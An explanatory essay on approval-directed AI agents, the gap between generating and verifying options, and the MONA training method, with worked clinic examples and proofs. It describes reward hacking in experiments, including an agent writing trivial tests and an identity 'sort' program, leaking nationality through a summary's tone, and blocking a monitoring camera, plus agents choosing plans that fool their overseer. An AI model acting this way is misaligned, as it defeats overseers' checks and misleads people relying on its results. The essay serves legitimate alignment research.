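# How far an AI trained on approval can outperform its overseer by finding better options

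## Finding an option and judging it are different abilities

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that chooses its actions by predicting how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate them. A group can also serve as the overseer. Each action, answer or plan to be rated is called a candidate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to AI systems that pursue goals in the world. Its main attraction is safety. For example, an agent that predicts its overseer's ratings well will not lie to the overseer, because the overseer would rate lying badly. But the design may limit the agent's usefulness, because if everything it does has to look good to one person, it is unclear how it could do much better than that person working alone.

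If an AI trained on approval can outperform its overseer by finding better options, it is because finding a good option is a different ability from judging one that someone else has found. Someone who cannot recall an actor's name can often pick it out of a list, and someone who cannot factor a large number can still check a proposed answer by multiplying. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a paper on factual knowledge in language models, traces the idea to memory research, which separates recall from recognition, and to theoretical computer science, which separates finding a solution from checking it. Technical papers on AI call the two abilities generation and verification. Judging is not always easier, and *The Future of Facts* points to reported cases in which models generate better than they verify.

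### The procedure

Before each decision, Christiano's agent estimates the rating that the overseer would give to every action under consideration, supposing the overseer had thought about it at length (a few hours, say). It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Write $S$ for the set of actions the agent searches and $r(a)$ for the overseer's considered rating of action $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's choice is

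$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in S} \; \mathbb{E}[r(a)],$$

where the expectation reflects the agent's uncertainty about what the overseer would say. The overseer does not have to sit and rate thousands of actions. The agent works from a prediction, which it can learn from occasional real ratings. The rating also comes before the action and rests on what the overseer expects to follow from it, so a plan that would work brilliantly for reasons the overseer cannot see earns nothing for its brilliance.

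The overseer's ratings need to reflect how much better or worse each outcome is, not just which action is best. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent believes that the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and some fixed rating to a detour, the agent takes the detour only when that rating is above 0.99.

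### Five options against ten thousand

Suppose the manager of a clinic wants to shorten the average wait. She thinks of five plans, estimates how many minutes each would save, and adopts the one with the highest estimate. An approval-directed agent searches ten thousand plans, including her five, and perfectly predicts the estimate she would give each one. Her judgement determines which plan is chosen in both cases. The figures below are invented, and her ratings are in minutes so that they are easy to compare with the time each plan would actually save.

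| Plan | Her rating (minutes saved) | True saving |
|---|---|---|
| Her own choice, top-rated of her five | 14 | 12 |
| The agent's choice, top-rated of the ten thousand | 31 | 24 |
| The best of the ten thousand | 22 | 30 |
| The best plan available to the clinic, which the agent never reached | 38, had she seen it | 40 |

The margin over the overseer is how much better the agent's chosen action is than the one the overseer would have chosen alone. Here it is 24 − 12 = 12 minutes. If $v(a)$ is the true value of action $a$, $\hat a$ is the agent's choice, and $a_H$ is the overseer's own choice, the margin is $v(\hat a) - v(a_H)$.

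The agent still falls 16 minutes short of the best plan available. If $a^*$ is that plan and $a_S$ is the best plan in the set the agent searched, the shortfall splits in two:

$$v(a^*) - v(\hat a) = \underbrace{[v(a^*) - v(a_S)]}_{\text{search: } 40-30=10} + \underbrace{[v(a_S) - v(\hat a)]}_{\text{judging: } 30-24=6}.$$

Ten of the sixteen lost minutes are lost because the agent never found the best plan. The other six are lost because it found a plan worth 30 minutes that the manager would have rated at only 22. Fixing one of these problems can gain more than its share of the loss. A perfect judge choosing from the same ten thousand plans would gain six minutes, but adding the best plan to the list would gain all sixteen, because the manager would have rated it highest.

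The margin can be zero or negative. Because her five plans are among the ten thousand, the agent's choice must be rated at least as high as her own, but its true value could be lower. If the plan she rated at 31 had really saved five minutes, the margin would have been minus seven. Wider search is certain to do no harm if her ratings put every pair of plans in the right order, but that is a demanding condition. The example also leaves out the loss that occurs when the agent predicts her ratings badly. Christiano doubted that this would be a serious obstacle for a capable system, since even a weak reasoner can learn broad regularities about what a person approves of.

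Researchers who draw many answers from a language model and keep one already measure these quantities, in the simpler case where an answer is either right or wrong. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses Pass@K, also called coverage, for the probability that at least one of K answers is correct. Its success rate is how often the judge selects a correct answer, and the generation-verification gap is Pass@K minus the success rate. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model produces at least one correct answer among its K attempts on 90, and the judge selects a correct one on 70. The gap is 20 points because the judge passed over a correct answer on 20 questions. The other 10 failures are failures of search, since the model produced no correct answer to select. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*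 (2026), a review of how researchers measure the returns to computing power, recommends reporting coverage separately from conditional selection accuracy, which is how often the judge picks a correct answer when there is one. Here that is 70 out of 90, or about 78%.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also uses the term "generation-verification gap", but there the gap is positive when selecting from several answers beats producing a single one. On the same invented figures, selecting scores 70 and a single answer scores 40, a gap of 30 points. The term can therefore mean either the improvement judging has achieved or the improvement it has missed. The paper's gap resembles the margin over the overseer, but its baseline is the model's own single attempt rather than what a person would have done.

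### The lesser of two abilities

Christiano wrote that the quality of his proposed agent's decisions is limited by the agent's ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower, because the agent acts only on what looks good to both. He then asked why an overseer would want such an agent instead of doing the work personally. The question is fair, because if the agent is far more able than the overseer, the limit is the overseer's ability, and the agent seems to have no advantage.

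The ceiling, which is the lesser of the overseer's ability and the agent's, makes sense if the overseer's ability means judging options. In the example, the agent can list a plan that saves 30 minutes, but the manager's ratings can extract only 24 minutes from that list, so the result is 24. The best plan she can come up with alone saves 12 minutes, so the agent can outperform her by a margin that depends on how much better she is at judging plans than at finding them. If her ability meant finding, the ceiling would be 12 minutes and the margin would vanish, but the procedure chose a plan that saves 24, and nothing in the formula depends on what she could have thought of.

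Even then, "minimum" is imprecise, because how well someone judges depends on which options are on the list. The manager would have recognised the 40-minute plan but did not recognise the 30-minute one. The agent can use only the options that it finds and the overseer also rates highly, and there can be few of these even when both are very able.

Christiano suggested that in simple settings the overseer can pick out the best action, rate it 1 and rate everything else 0. An agent that knew exactly what the overseer would say would then do exactly what the overseer instructs, and he accepted that the minimum in that case is just the overseer's capabilities. If the manager picks her winner from the five plans she thought of and marks down the other 9,995 for not being it, the agent is limited to what she can find herself, and its margin over her is zero. For the agent to do better, she has to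 judge each plan on its merits, including the ones she would never have thought of.

His chess example shows what the agent gives up. A player that simply wants to win should make good moves, whereas an approval-directed player makes moves that its overseer thinks are good. Chess also gives the agent unusually little room to outperform its overseer, because a typical position offers only a few dozen legal moves and the overseer can list them all. If the agent searches the same moves and chooses by the overseer's considered ratings, it plays the move the overseer would have played after the same amount of thought, however much stronger the agent is. The agent can outperform the overseer when the candidates are whole lines of play, because there are far too many to list and a person may well see the point of a sacrifice once shown the next five moves.

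Longer consideration raises the ceiling by making the overseer a better judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the limit of this improvement as an oversight signal as good as the one a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. With such a signal, little or none of the shortfall would come from judging. The paper illustrates how far away this is with a human overseer trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

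In some fields, the overseer cannot even understand the options the AI finds. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, a 2026 essay by a critic of the training methods that Christiano developed for such agents, discusses a worry that the researcher Abram Demski raised in 2018. An AI inventing new nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances" (the phrase is deliberate gibberish). A supervisor who doesn't know what the words mean cannot rate the plan, so the agent's thinking remains limited by the supervisor's competence and knowledge. *MONA* (2025), which presents a training method based on overseer approval, is more hopeful because it assumes that evaluating plans is in practice easier than generating and carrying them out. But its overseer also approves actions only as far as the overseer can see why they help.

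### Imitation, outcomes and speed

An agent that imitates its overseer looks similar to one trained on approval, but it can achieve much less. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. This is appealing because the copycat never does anything the user wouldn't do, which rules out most catastrophes. But it also can't outperform the user by finding better options. A perfect copy of the clinic manager thinks of five plans and adopts the one that saves 12 minutes.

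An imperfect copy can do much worse. Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. Stacking slowly matches the human's behaviour 0% of the time and knocking the blocks over matches it 5% of the time, so on many natural measures of resemblance the robot imitates best by failing on every attempt. Everyone would prefer the slow, successful stack, and an overseer rating the two would choose it even though the human never stacks that way. Christiano concluded that the sensible response is to go back to maximising something, and he named a rater's score for actions as one candidate.

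The two designs are more alike than the block example suggests. One can describe an approval-directed agent as imitating an unusual person who goes through the entire list and thinks hard about each item before acting. A copy of that person would adopt the 24-minute plan. The agent's advantage over ordinary imitation comes from the length of the list and the time spent on it.

Christiano's other option was an agent that maximises over outcomes. An agent that pursued short waiting times directly and forecast them accurately would adopt the 30-minute plan whatever the manager thought of it, which would recover the whole judging loss. But if the outcome it pursued were a good report from the manager, it could get one by deceiving her. Under approval direction, the manager rates the plan to deceive her before she has been deceived, and generally rates it low. Pursuing an outcome that nobody's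 opinion can alter also avoids this problem, but somebody has to specify that outcome correctly, and Christiano thought that approval was easier to define and that mistakes would do less harm. With approval direction, the clinic roughly trades the six minutes for protection against deception and badly specified outcomes.

Saving the manager time or money is different from finding her a better plan. An agent that picks her own 12-minute plan in one second saves her an afternoon, but its margin over her is zero. The distinction blurs if she has enough time to judge every plan. At three hours each, ten thousand plans would take her 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work, and if somebody gave her the list, she would end up with the same 24-minute plan as the agent. Compared with that manager, the agent is only faster and cheaper. The useful baseline is the manager as she is, with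 the options she would really think of and the time she would really spend. Even in fifteen years, she might not think of some of the ten thousand plans on her own, because they might depend on techniques she has never heard of.

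## The view that approval leaves room to outperform the overseer

The clinic manager's agent can outperform her only to the extent that she is better at judging plans than at finding them. On the optimistic view, most people are much better at judging options than at finding them in most kinds of work, so an agent that depends on their approval still has plenty of room to outperform them. The alignment researcher Jan Leike made this a general principle. A group at Google DeepMind built a training method that relies on it and proved that the method never does worse than the overseer if the ratings are accurate.

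### Leike's principle

Leike, then at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" across many domains. His formal example is that computer scientists widely believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. His everyday examples are more relevant to an overseer. Shoppers can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either, and spectators can see who is playing well in a sport they play badly. Employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and Leike argues that if these assessments carried no information, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

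Leike gives the most detail on academic research, which he concedes is notoriously hard to evaluate. A paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while reviewing it takes 12 hours if four reviewers spend three hours each. When the conference gave the same papers to separate committees, they agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. Leike concludes that review provides a lot of signal for about a hundredth of the effort. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy.

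Several of the other examples rely on seeing results. The spectator has a scoreboard and the shopper can read reviews by people who have used the phone for months, but an approval-directed agent needs its rating before there are any results. Leike himself asks whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write if the evaluator isn't allowed to run it. He suggests that when the code might contain a hidden trap, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the trap.

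He also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Nutritional supplements are hard for buyers to evaluate without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) again acknowledged the cryptographic exceptions but maintained that the principle holds for academic research, including AI alignment research. He had defended the alignment case in his 2022 essay by arguing that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it separately. That would be bad for human researchers too, but this doesn't show that the principle is true.

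### Training one step at a time

*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns the principle into a way of training agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the total reward over a whole task, so the agent can learn to make a move that brings no immediate reward because it sets up a large reward later. In the same way, it can learn to cheat in stages, for example by weakening a test and then passing it, which Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking.

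Under MONA, the agent learns from one step at a time. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones, which makes the training myopic. On its own this would produce an agent with little reason to prepare for anything, so the overseer adds a rating of how much each action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. If $r^I(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A(s,a)$ is the overseer's rating of its future usefulness, training aims for an agent that chooses

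$$\mu(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right].$$

All the foresight that training rewards therefore comes from the overseer. The overseer can put a great deal of work into judging an action, by asking the agent to explain it or even by commissioning a research project, but must not look at what the action led to. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good.

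### Why accurate ratings are enough

Theorem C.4 in *MONA* concerns an overseer who would handle the task in some particular way, not necessarily a good one. Suppose her rating of each action equals the true value of what would follow if the agent took that action and she then took over. Under the theorem, an agent that chooses the action with the highest combined reward and rating does at least as well as she would, from every situation. The paper's short proof cites a textbook result, the policy improvement theorem, but the full argument is easy to give for a task with a fixed number of steps.

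Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the overseer would take in situation $s$. Let $V_k(s)$ be the total reward she can expect from $s$ with $k$ steps left if she acts throughout, with $V_0(s) = 0$. The value of taking action $a$ first and then handing over to her is

$$Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. By assumption the agent sees exactly these values, and it takes the action $\mu(s)$ with the highest one. Her own action is among the options, so

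$$Q_k(s,\mu(s)) \ge Q_k(s,\pi(s)) = V_k(s).$$

This covers a single change of action followed by the overseer. The agent actually makes all the choices, so write $W_k(s)$ for the total reward it can expect with $k$ steps left. With one step left nothing follows, and the inequality above already gives $W_1(s) \ge V_1(s)$. Now suppose the agent does at least as well as the overseer from every situation with $k-1$ steps left. Then

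$$W_k(s) = r(s,\mu(s)) + \mathbb{E}[W_{k-1}(s')] \ge r(s,\mu(s)) + \mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(s')] = Q_k(s,\mu(s)) \ge V_k(s).$$

So the agent also does at least as well with $k$ steps left, and we can extend this to a task of any length by repeating the argument.

The margin is zero if the overseer already takes the highest-valued action in every situation. It is positive whenever the agent reaches a situation in which some action has a higher value than the one she would take. A perfect imitator of the overseer would earn exactly $V_k(s)$, so Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as zero steps of improvement over the expert and MONA as one step. "Value" here means the reward the task supplies. If that reward is a poor measure of what people want, the theorem guarantees a high score but not a result they want.

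Suppose the clinic manager has two months to cut waiting times and makes one change each month. The figures are again invented, and this time her ratings are accurate.

| First change | Minutes saved by it | Saved by the follow-up she would choose | Saved by the best follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone reminders (her own choice) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Online booking | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| One shared queue for all doctors | 0 | 6 | 20 |

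Alone, she would save 3 + 4 = 7 minutes. If she values each first change assuming that she will choose the follow-up, the totals are 7, 10 and 6, so the agent introduces online booking. In the second month the agent lists follow-ups she hadn't thought of, she rates them correctly, and it takes the one that saves 8 minutes. The total is 13 minutes, six more than she would have saved alone. It is also three more than she expected when she approved online booking, because the agent again found a better option than she would have.

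The agent still misses the shared queue, which could have saved 20 minutes. The overseer valued it at only 6 because she assumed the next steps would be the ones she would take herself. Theorem C.3 covers ratings that assume the best possible continuation. With those ratings, the totals become 9, 13 and 20, so the agent chooses the shared queue and saves all 20 minutes. In general, an agent given ratings with such ideal foresight is optimal. Farquhar and colleagues call this an "existence proof" that their method can find the best way to do any task if the feedback is good enough. But an overseer able to give those ratings could act optimally herself, given only a list of her options. Theorem C.4 is more informative about how an agent can outperform an imperfect overseer, because it assumes only that she can predict the results of her own way of working.

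### When the ratings are wrong

Even that is a lot to ask, since no overseer predicts perfectly. The cost of errors has a simple bound, which is not in *MONA* but follows from standard results in reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent sees estimates $\tilde Q_k(s,a)$ that are each within $e$ of the true value $Q_k(s,a)$. It picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest estimate, while the truly best action is $a^\dagger$. Then

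$$Q_k(s,\hat a) \ge \tilde Q_k(s,\hat a) - e \ge \tilde Q_k(s,a^\dagger) - e \ge Q_k(s,a^\dagger) - 2e.$$

The first inequality holds because the overseer can have overrated the chosen action by at most $e$. The second holds because the agent chose the action with the highest estimate, and the third because she can have underrated the best action by at most $e$. The chosen action is therefore at most $2e$ worse than the best. In the original clinic example, the manager rated a 30-minute plan at 22 minutes, an error of eight. If that was her largest error, the agent's choice could have been up to 16 minutes worse than the best plan it had found. It was actually six minutes worse.

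Over several steps the losses can add up. The best action is worth at least as much as the overseer's own, so $Q_k(s,\hat a) \ge V_k(s) - 2e$. Suppose that with $k-1$ steps left the agent can end at most $2e(k-1)$ below the overseer. Writing $W_k$ now for the reward of the agent that relies on the flawed estimates,

$$W_k(s) \ge r(s,\hat a) + \mathbb{E}[V_{k-1}(s')] - 2e(k-1) = Q_k(s,\hat a) - 2e(k-1) \ge V_k(s) - 2ek.$$

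So over a task of $T$ steps, the agent can end at most $2eT$ below the overseer. With 20 steps and ratings that are off by up to half a minute, it could do 20 minutes worse than she would have alone. That would require bad luck at every step, with the overseer underrating her own action by half a minute and overrating, by the same amount, an action that is a full minute worse.

By the same argument, if the best available action always beats the overseer's own choice by at least $g$, the agent's margin is at least $(g - 2e)T$, so it is sure to outperform the overseer when $g > 2e$. If the overseer misses improvements worth three minutes at every step, the agent does at least as well as the overseer even when the ratings are wrong by up to a minute and a half. Leike's principle claims, in effect, that $g$ is usually large compared with $e$. But $e$ is the largest error on any action the agent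 considers, so considering more actions can raise it and never lowers it. A single absurd plan that the manager overrates by an hour makes the guarantee worthless, even if her other ratings are nearly perfect.

Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate ratings in a small grid world by adding random noise to perfect ones. The agent behaved as intended more consistently when the ratings were more accurate. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a setting at which the agent performed well without cheating, although it then had to plan more than one step ahead. This is a fairly easy test, because the agent has only a few moves to choose from at each step and the noise doesn't systematically favour bad moves that look good, as a person's errors might.

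### What the overseer has to foresee

In the two-month example, the manager undervalued the shared queue because she assumed she would have to finish the job. *MONA* lists six ways to produce a rating, in roughly decreasing order of safety, and rating under that assumption is only one of them.

| Source of the rating | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | First moves that would help her finish it |
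| The overseer predicts the action's value if the agent carries on | Any move whose usefulness she can see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Moves the predictor understands, including cheats it expects to score well |
| The overseer finishes the task in an accurate simulator or for real | Moves that nudge her into completing a cheat without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Most of what ordinary reinforcement learning teaches, except tricks the simulator can't reproduce |
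| The overseer sees the real result and scores it as ordinary training would | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The difference between the first two methods matters most for the size of the margin. Under the first, the overseer can approve a plan's opening move only if she could complete the whole plan herself. Theorem C.4 assumes this kind of rating, which Farquhar and colleagues think is probably too restrictive. Under the second, she only has to predict how useful the move will be when the agent follows it up. The clinic manager might not know how to staff a shared queue, but she could reasonably expect an agent that has found good schedules before to find one that saves at least 15 minutes. She would then rate the queue above online booking, and the agent would save 20 minutes. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases, but here they are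 relying on Leike's principle, and the theorem no longer applies as stated. The manager's errors could well be larger under this method, because she has to predict an agent that may be better than she is.

### An agent that writes its own tests

The most realistic experiment in *MONA* uses programming. The agent, an AI model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests that a correct program should pass. In a second step, it writes the program. A fixed copy of the same model oversees the first step, scoring each test for validity and correctness but ignoring how well the tests cover the problem. In the second step, the agent is rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for long code. The dataset contains 1,149 problems, 649 of them for training, and each has separate high-quality tests that the agent never sees.

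Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a strong incentive to write easy tests, because the reward for passing them also reinforces the step in which it wrote them. The score for test quality also counts only a tenth as much as the score for the program. MONA uses the same rewards but doesn't apply the reward for passing the tests to the step that writes them, so the agent gains nothing by making them easy. Farquhar and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times with different random seeds. They told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because without this instruction it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it.

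The agents trained in the ordinary way scored higher than the MONA agents on the measured reward but lower on the hidden tests. On one problem that asked for a sorted list, an ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. In the other two settings, loan decisions and a grid world with a camera, ordinary training also taught agents to cheat and MONA did not.

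This shows that an overseer doesn't have to spot a cheat to prevent it. The overseer did not reward coverage, so ten copies of a trivial test could score as well as ten thorough tests, but the MONA agent still had no incentive to write the trivial ones. However, the experiment does not measure how far the agent can outperform its overseer, because the paper does not compare the trained agent's programs with any the overseer would have written. The overseer was the same model without the instruction to program badly, so it was probably the better programmer at the start. It also didn't have to judge the program by reading it, because the second reward came from running it. And MONA cannot stop cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer.

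The loan setting shows why the source of the rating matters. The agent summarised an application and then used the summary to decide on it, and it was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. When the summary was rated by having a frozen model make the decision and checking the result, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Myopic training did not prevent this, because the rating depended on the outcome of that decision.

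*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, tested learned ratings in the same grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches it. In Google DeepMind's released data, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with ideal ratings never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal ratings with two learned classifiers, which estimated the chances that a move leads to the intended behaviour and to cheating, and used the difference as the rating. The best such agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

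Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, which is probably at least part of the explanation. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it gives little evidence of how well an agent with learned ratings could eventually do. But it does show that an agent can avoid cheating by achieving almost nothing, so a cheating rate of zero is no evidence that an agent has a useful margin over its overseer.

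### Giving up good plans that nobody understands

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, MONA, prevents an agent from learning excellent strategies that the overseer can't understand, as well as harmful ones. They say that AlphaGo's Move 37, which baffled expert Go players before they recognised it as brilliant, would be difficult or impossible to reach this way. Almost by definition, MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training. For this reason they advised against using it on 2025 systems, which they thought had limited capacity for harm, and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo has questioned the value of myopic training altogether.

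A developer can recover some of the lost performance by letting the agent plan several steps ahead. In the grid world, longer planning tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. Planning further ahead can also lower performance. In a three-step problem in *MONA*, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* nevertheless suggests that people may still be able to rate a superhuman system's actions well. In its example, a software developer sees that a test covers an important corner case but would never have thought of writing that test. The optimistic view depends on overseers recognising good options they couldn't have found themselves. But a test case is short, and the developer already understands the program it is meant to check. We can't tell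 from this example how often people could do the same with a long research plan or a design based on unfamiliar science.

Leike has become more optimistic about alignment overall, but he regards that harder case as unsolved. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026 while he was working at Anthropic, he wrote that researchers could still read and understand what their models produced, and that many current methods would no longer work the same way once they couldn't. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight on hard tasks without clear-cut answers and had made little progress. He proposes an approach that would require less of the overseer, in which people build an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, check its work in a field they know well, and leave it to work out how to align anything smarter. Even then, he expects that "research taste",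 the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, could be a bottleneck because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably.

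## The view that judging is often as hard as finding

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people find Leike's principle appealing largely because they draw on a biased sample. People mostly delegate work they can easily check, so those are the examples that come to mind. He argues that in many other kinds of work, telling whether something is good takes about as much skill as making it. Christiano debated this with him in 2022, and they disagreed partly about how common the hard cases are and partly about how much an overseer needs to be able to judge.

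### Factoring and the class NP

One way to factor 8,051 is to try dividing it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes fail and the 23rd works, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Somebody who has the two factors can check them with a single multiplication.

The gap becomes enormous for larger numbers. Suppose the number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Multiplying them by the method taught in school takes about a million single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in a split second. Finding them by trying every smaller prime would take more than $10^{995}$ divisions. Faster methods exist, but recovering the primes is still practically impossible. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that internet security depends on this.

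Computer scientists place such problems in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the question "does this number have a factor between 2 and 90?", the evidence is the factor. In symbols, there is a quick checking procedure $V$ such that, for every question $x$,

$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{there is a short } w \text{ with } V(x,w) = 1,$$

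where "quick" and "short" mean that the number of steps and the length of $w$ grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly with no evidence to help it. The P ≠ NP conjecture that Leike cites is that some questions in NP lie outside P.

NP includes many practical problems in scheduling, routing and packing, but a problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Wentworth therefore objects to concluding that checking is easier than finding in general. The conjecture implies only that checking is easier than finding for some problems selected for easy checking, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim". We can't infer from it whether a clinic manager can check a plan for reducing waiting times.

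### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, because a program that prints one word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a checker gave the right answer for every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so such a checker cannot exist.

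Turing's proof only rules out a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it halts. People can still judge many particular programs. For example, a program with no loops and no procedures that call themselves obviously halts. Judging is difficult because a judge has to deal with any program they are given, whereas someone writing a program can stick to the kinds they understand.

Christiano replied that the judge can reject an option that is hard to evaluate and ask for another. He compared the problem to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The helper can build a 12-inch pile, which anybody can see is tall enough. Judging a 6.0000001-inch pile would require very precise instruments and a philosophical discussion of what "tall" means, but the person who asked can request a taller one. Similarly, somebody who wants a program that halts can reject one that halts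 only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and ask for another.

An overseer can do the same to an approval-directed agent by giving a low rating to anything she can't follow. Website developers already use a version of this. It is easy to write harmless HTML, the code that describes a web page, but hard to confirm that a stranger's HTML is harmless. Many sites therefore accept only a simpler format in which users can do little damage. This also keeps honest users from doing some things that HTML would allow.

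A manager can also ask the agent for evidence along with the candidate. Anybody can make a 2,000-digit number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Nobody knows a practical way to tell whether a stranger's 2,000-digit number has this property, but if the stranger supplies the primes, the check is quick. Most plans, though, have no equivalent of the two primes. The manager can ask the agent to explain why a plan will work, but she then has to judge the explanation.

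### Refrigerators, contractors and experts

Christiano said that most people's belief in easy checking comes from everyday experience, not from computer science. Wentworth (2024) draws the opposite lesson from that experience in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he researched any one of the objects around his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little incentive to remove them. One of his examples is a desk and screen that hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, his neck hurts hours later, and it takes some investigation to work out why.

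A reader who shared Christiano's view answered that hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter to this argument only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. Wentworth could not build a refrigerator. Wentworth is comparing his refrigerator with the best one he could have had, while his critic is comparing it with the one he would have made. Shoppers who judge poorly usually end up with something far worse than the best option but still far better than what they could make themselves.

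This reply works less well where doing the job yourself would avoid the flaw. Wentworth imagines paying a contractor to write part of an app and receiving a large chunk of code. He wants to know whether it does what he wants and has any security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle prove that a program meets a specification, but he finds that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the program, and he would still worry about the proof's assumptions. If he had written the code himself, he would probably have made mistakes, but he would not have had to work out what somebody else was trying to do or whether they had hidden something.

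Choosing an expert raises a similar problem. Wentworth believes that in most fields the hard part is knowing what questions to ask and what to pay attention to. He thinks this applies even to hackers. A non-expert can test whether a particular hack works, but wouldn't think to ask whether other people will be able to understand the code and modify it later, which a good programmer also cares about. If he is right, an overseer who lacks the skill to find good options often lacks the skill to recognise them too.

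For some tasks, even seeing the result doesn't help an overseer judge the work. Wentworth describes a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch. The product fails if any part fails. When it fails, the worker who made a backup connector can't tell whether the connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project.

Wentworth chose these cases, just as Leike chose his, so they don't show that judging is usually as hard as finding. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives examples of tasks where checking is easier than finding an answer, about as hard, or harder. A sudoku is hard to solve and trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli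 in seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but somebody who has already written thorough tests can check any number of attempts quickly.

### Candidates chosen to fool the judge

Wentworth thinks checking is especially hard when somebody is trying to get a bad candidate past the judge. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He also argued that although investigators don't catch all fraud, delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching it.

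A meaningful chance of catching a flawed proposal may be enough when proposals come from people, who make few attempts and fear punishment, but it may not be enough when they come from a search. Suppose a reviewer catches 999 of every 1,000 flawed proposals. An author who submits one flawed proposal will almost certainly be caught, but an author who can predict the reviewer's decisions can draft thousands in private and submit only one that will pass. An approval-directed agent can also predict its overseer's decisions, so it is in the second author's position even if it doesn't intend to deceive anybody. If the overseer would mistakenly rate a bad plan highest, the agent will choose that plan. Letting her send back plans she doubts doesn't help, because she wouldn't doubt this one.

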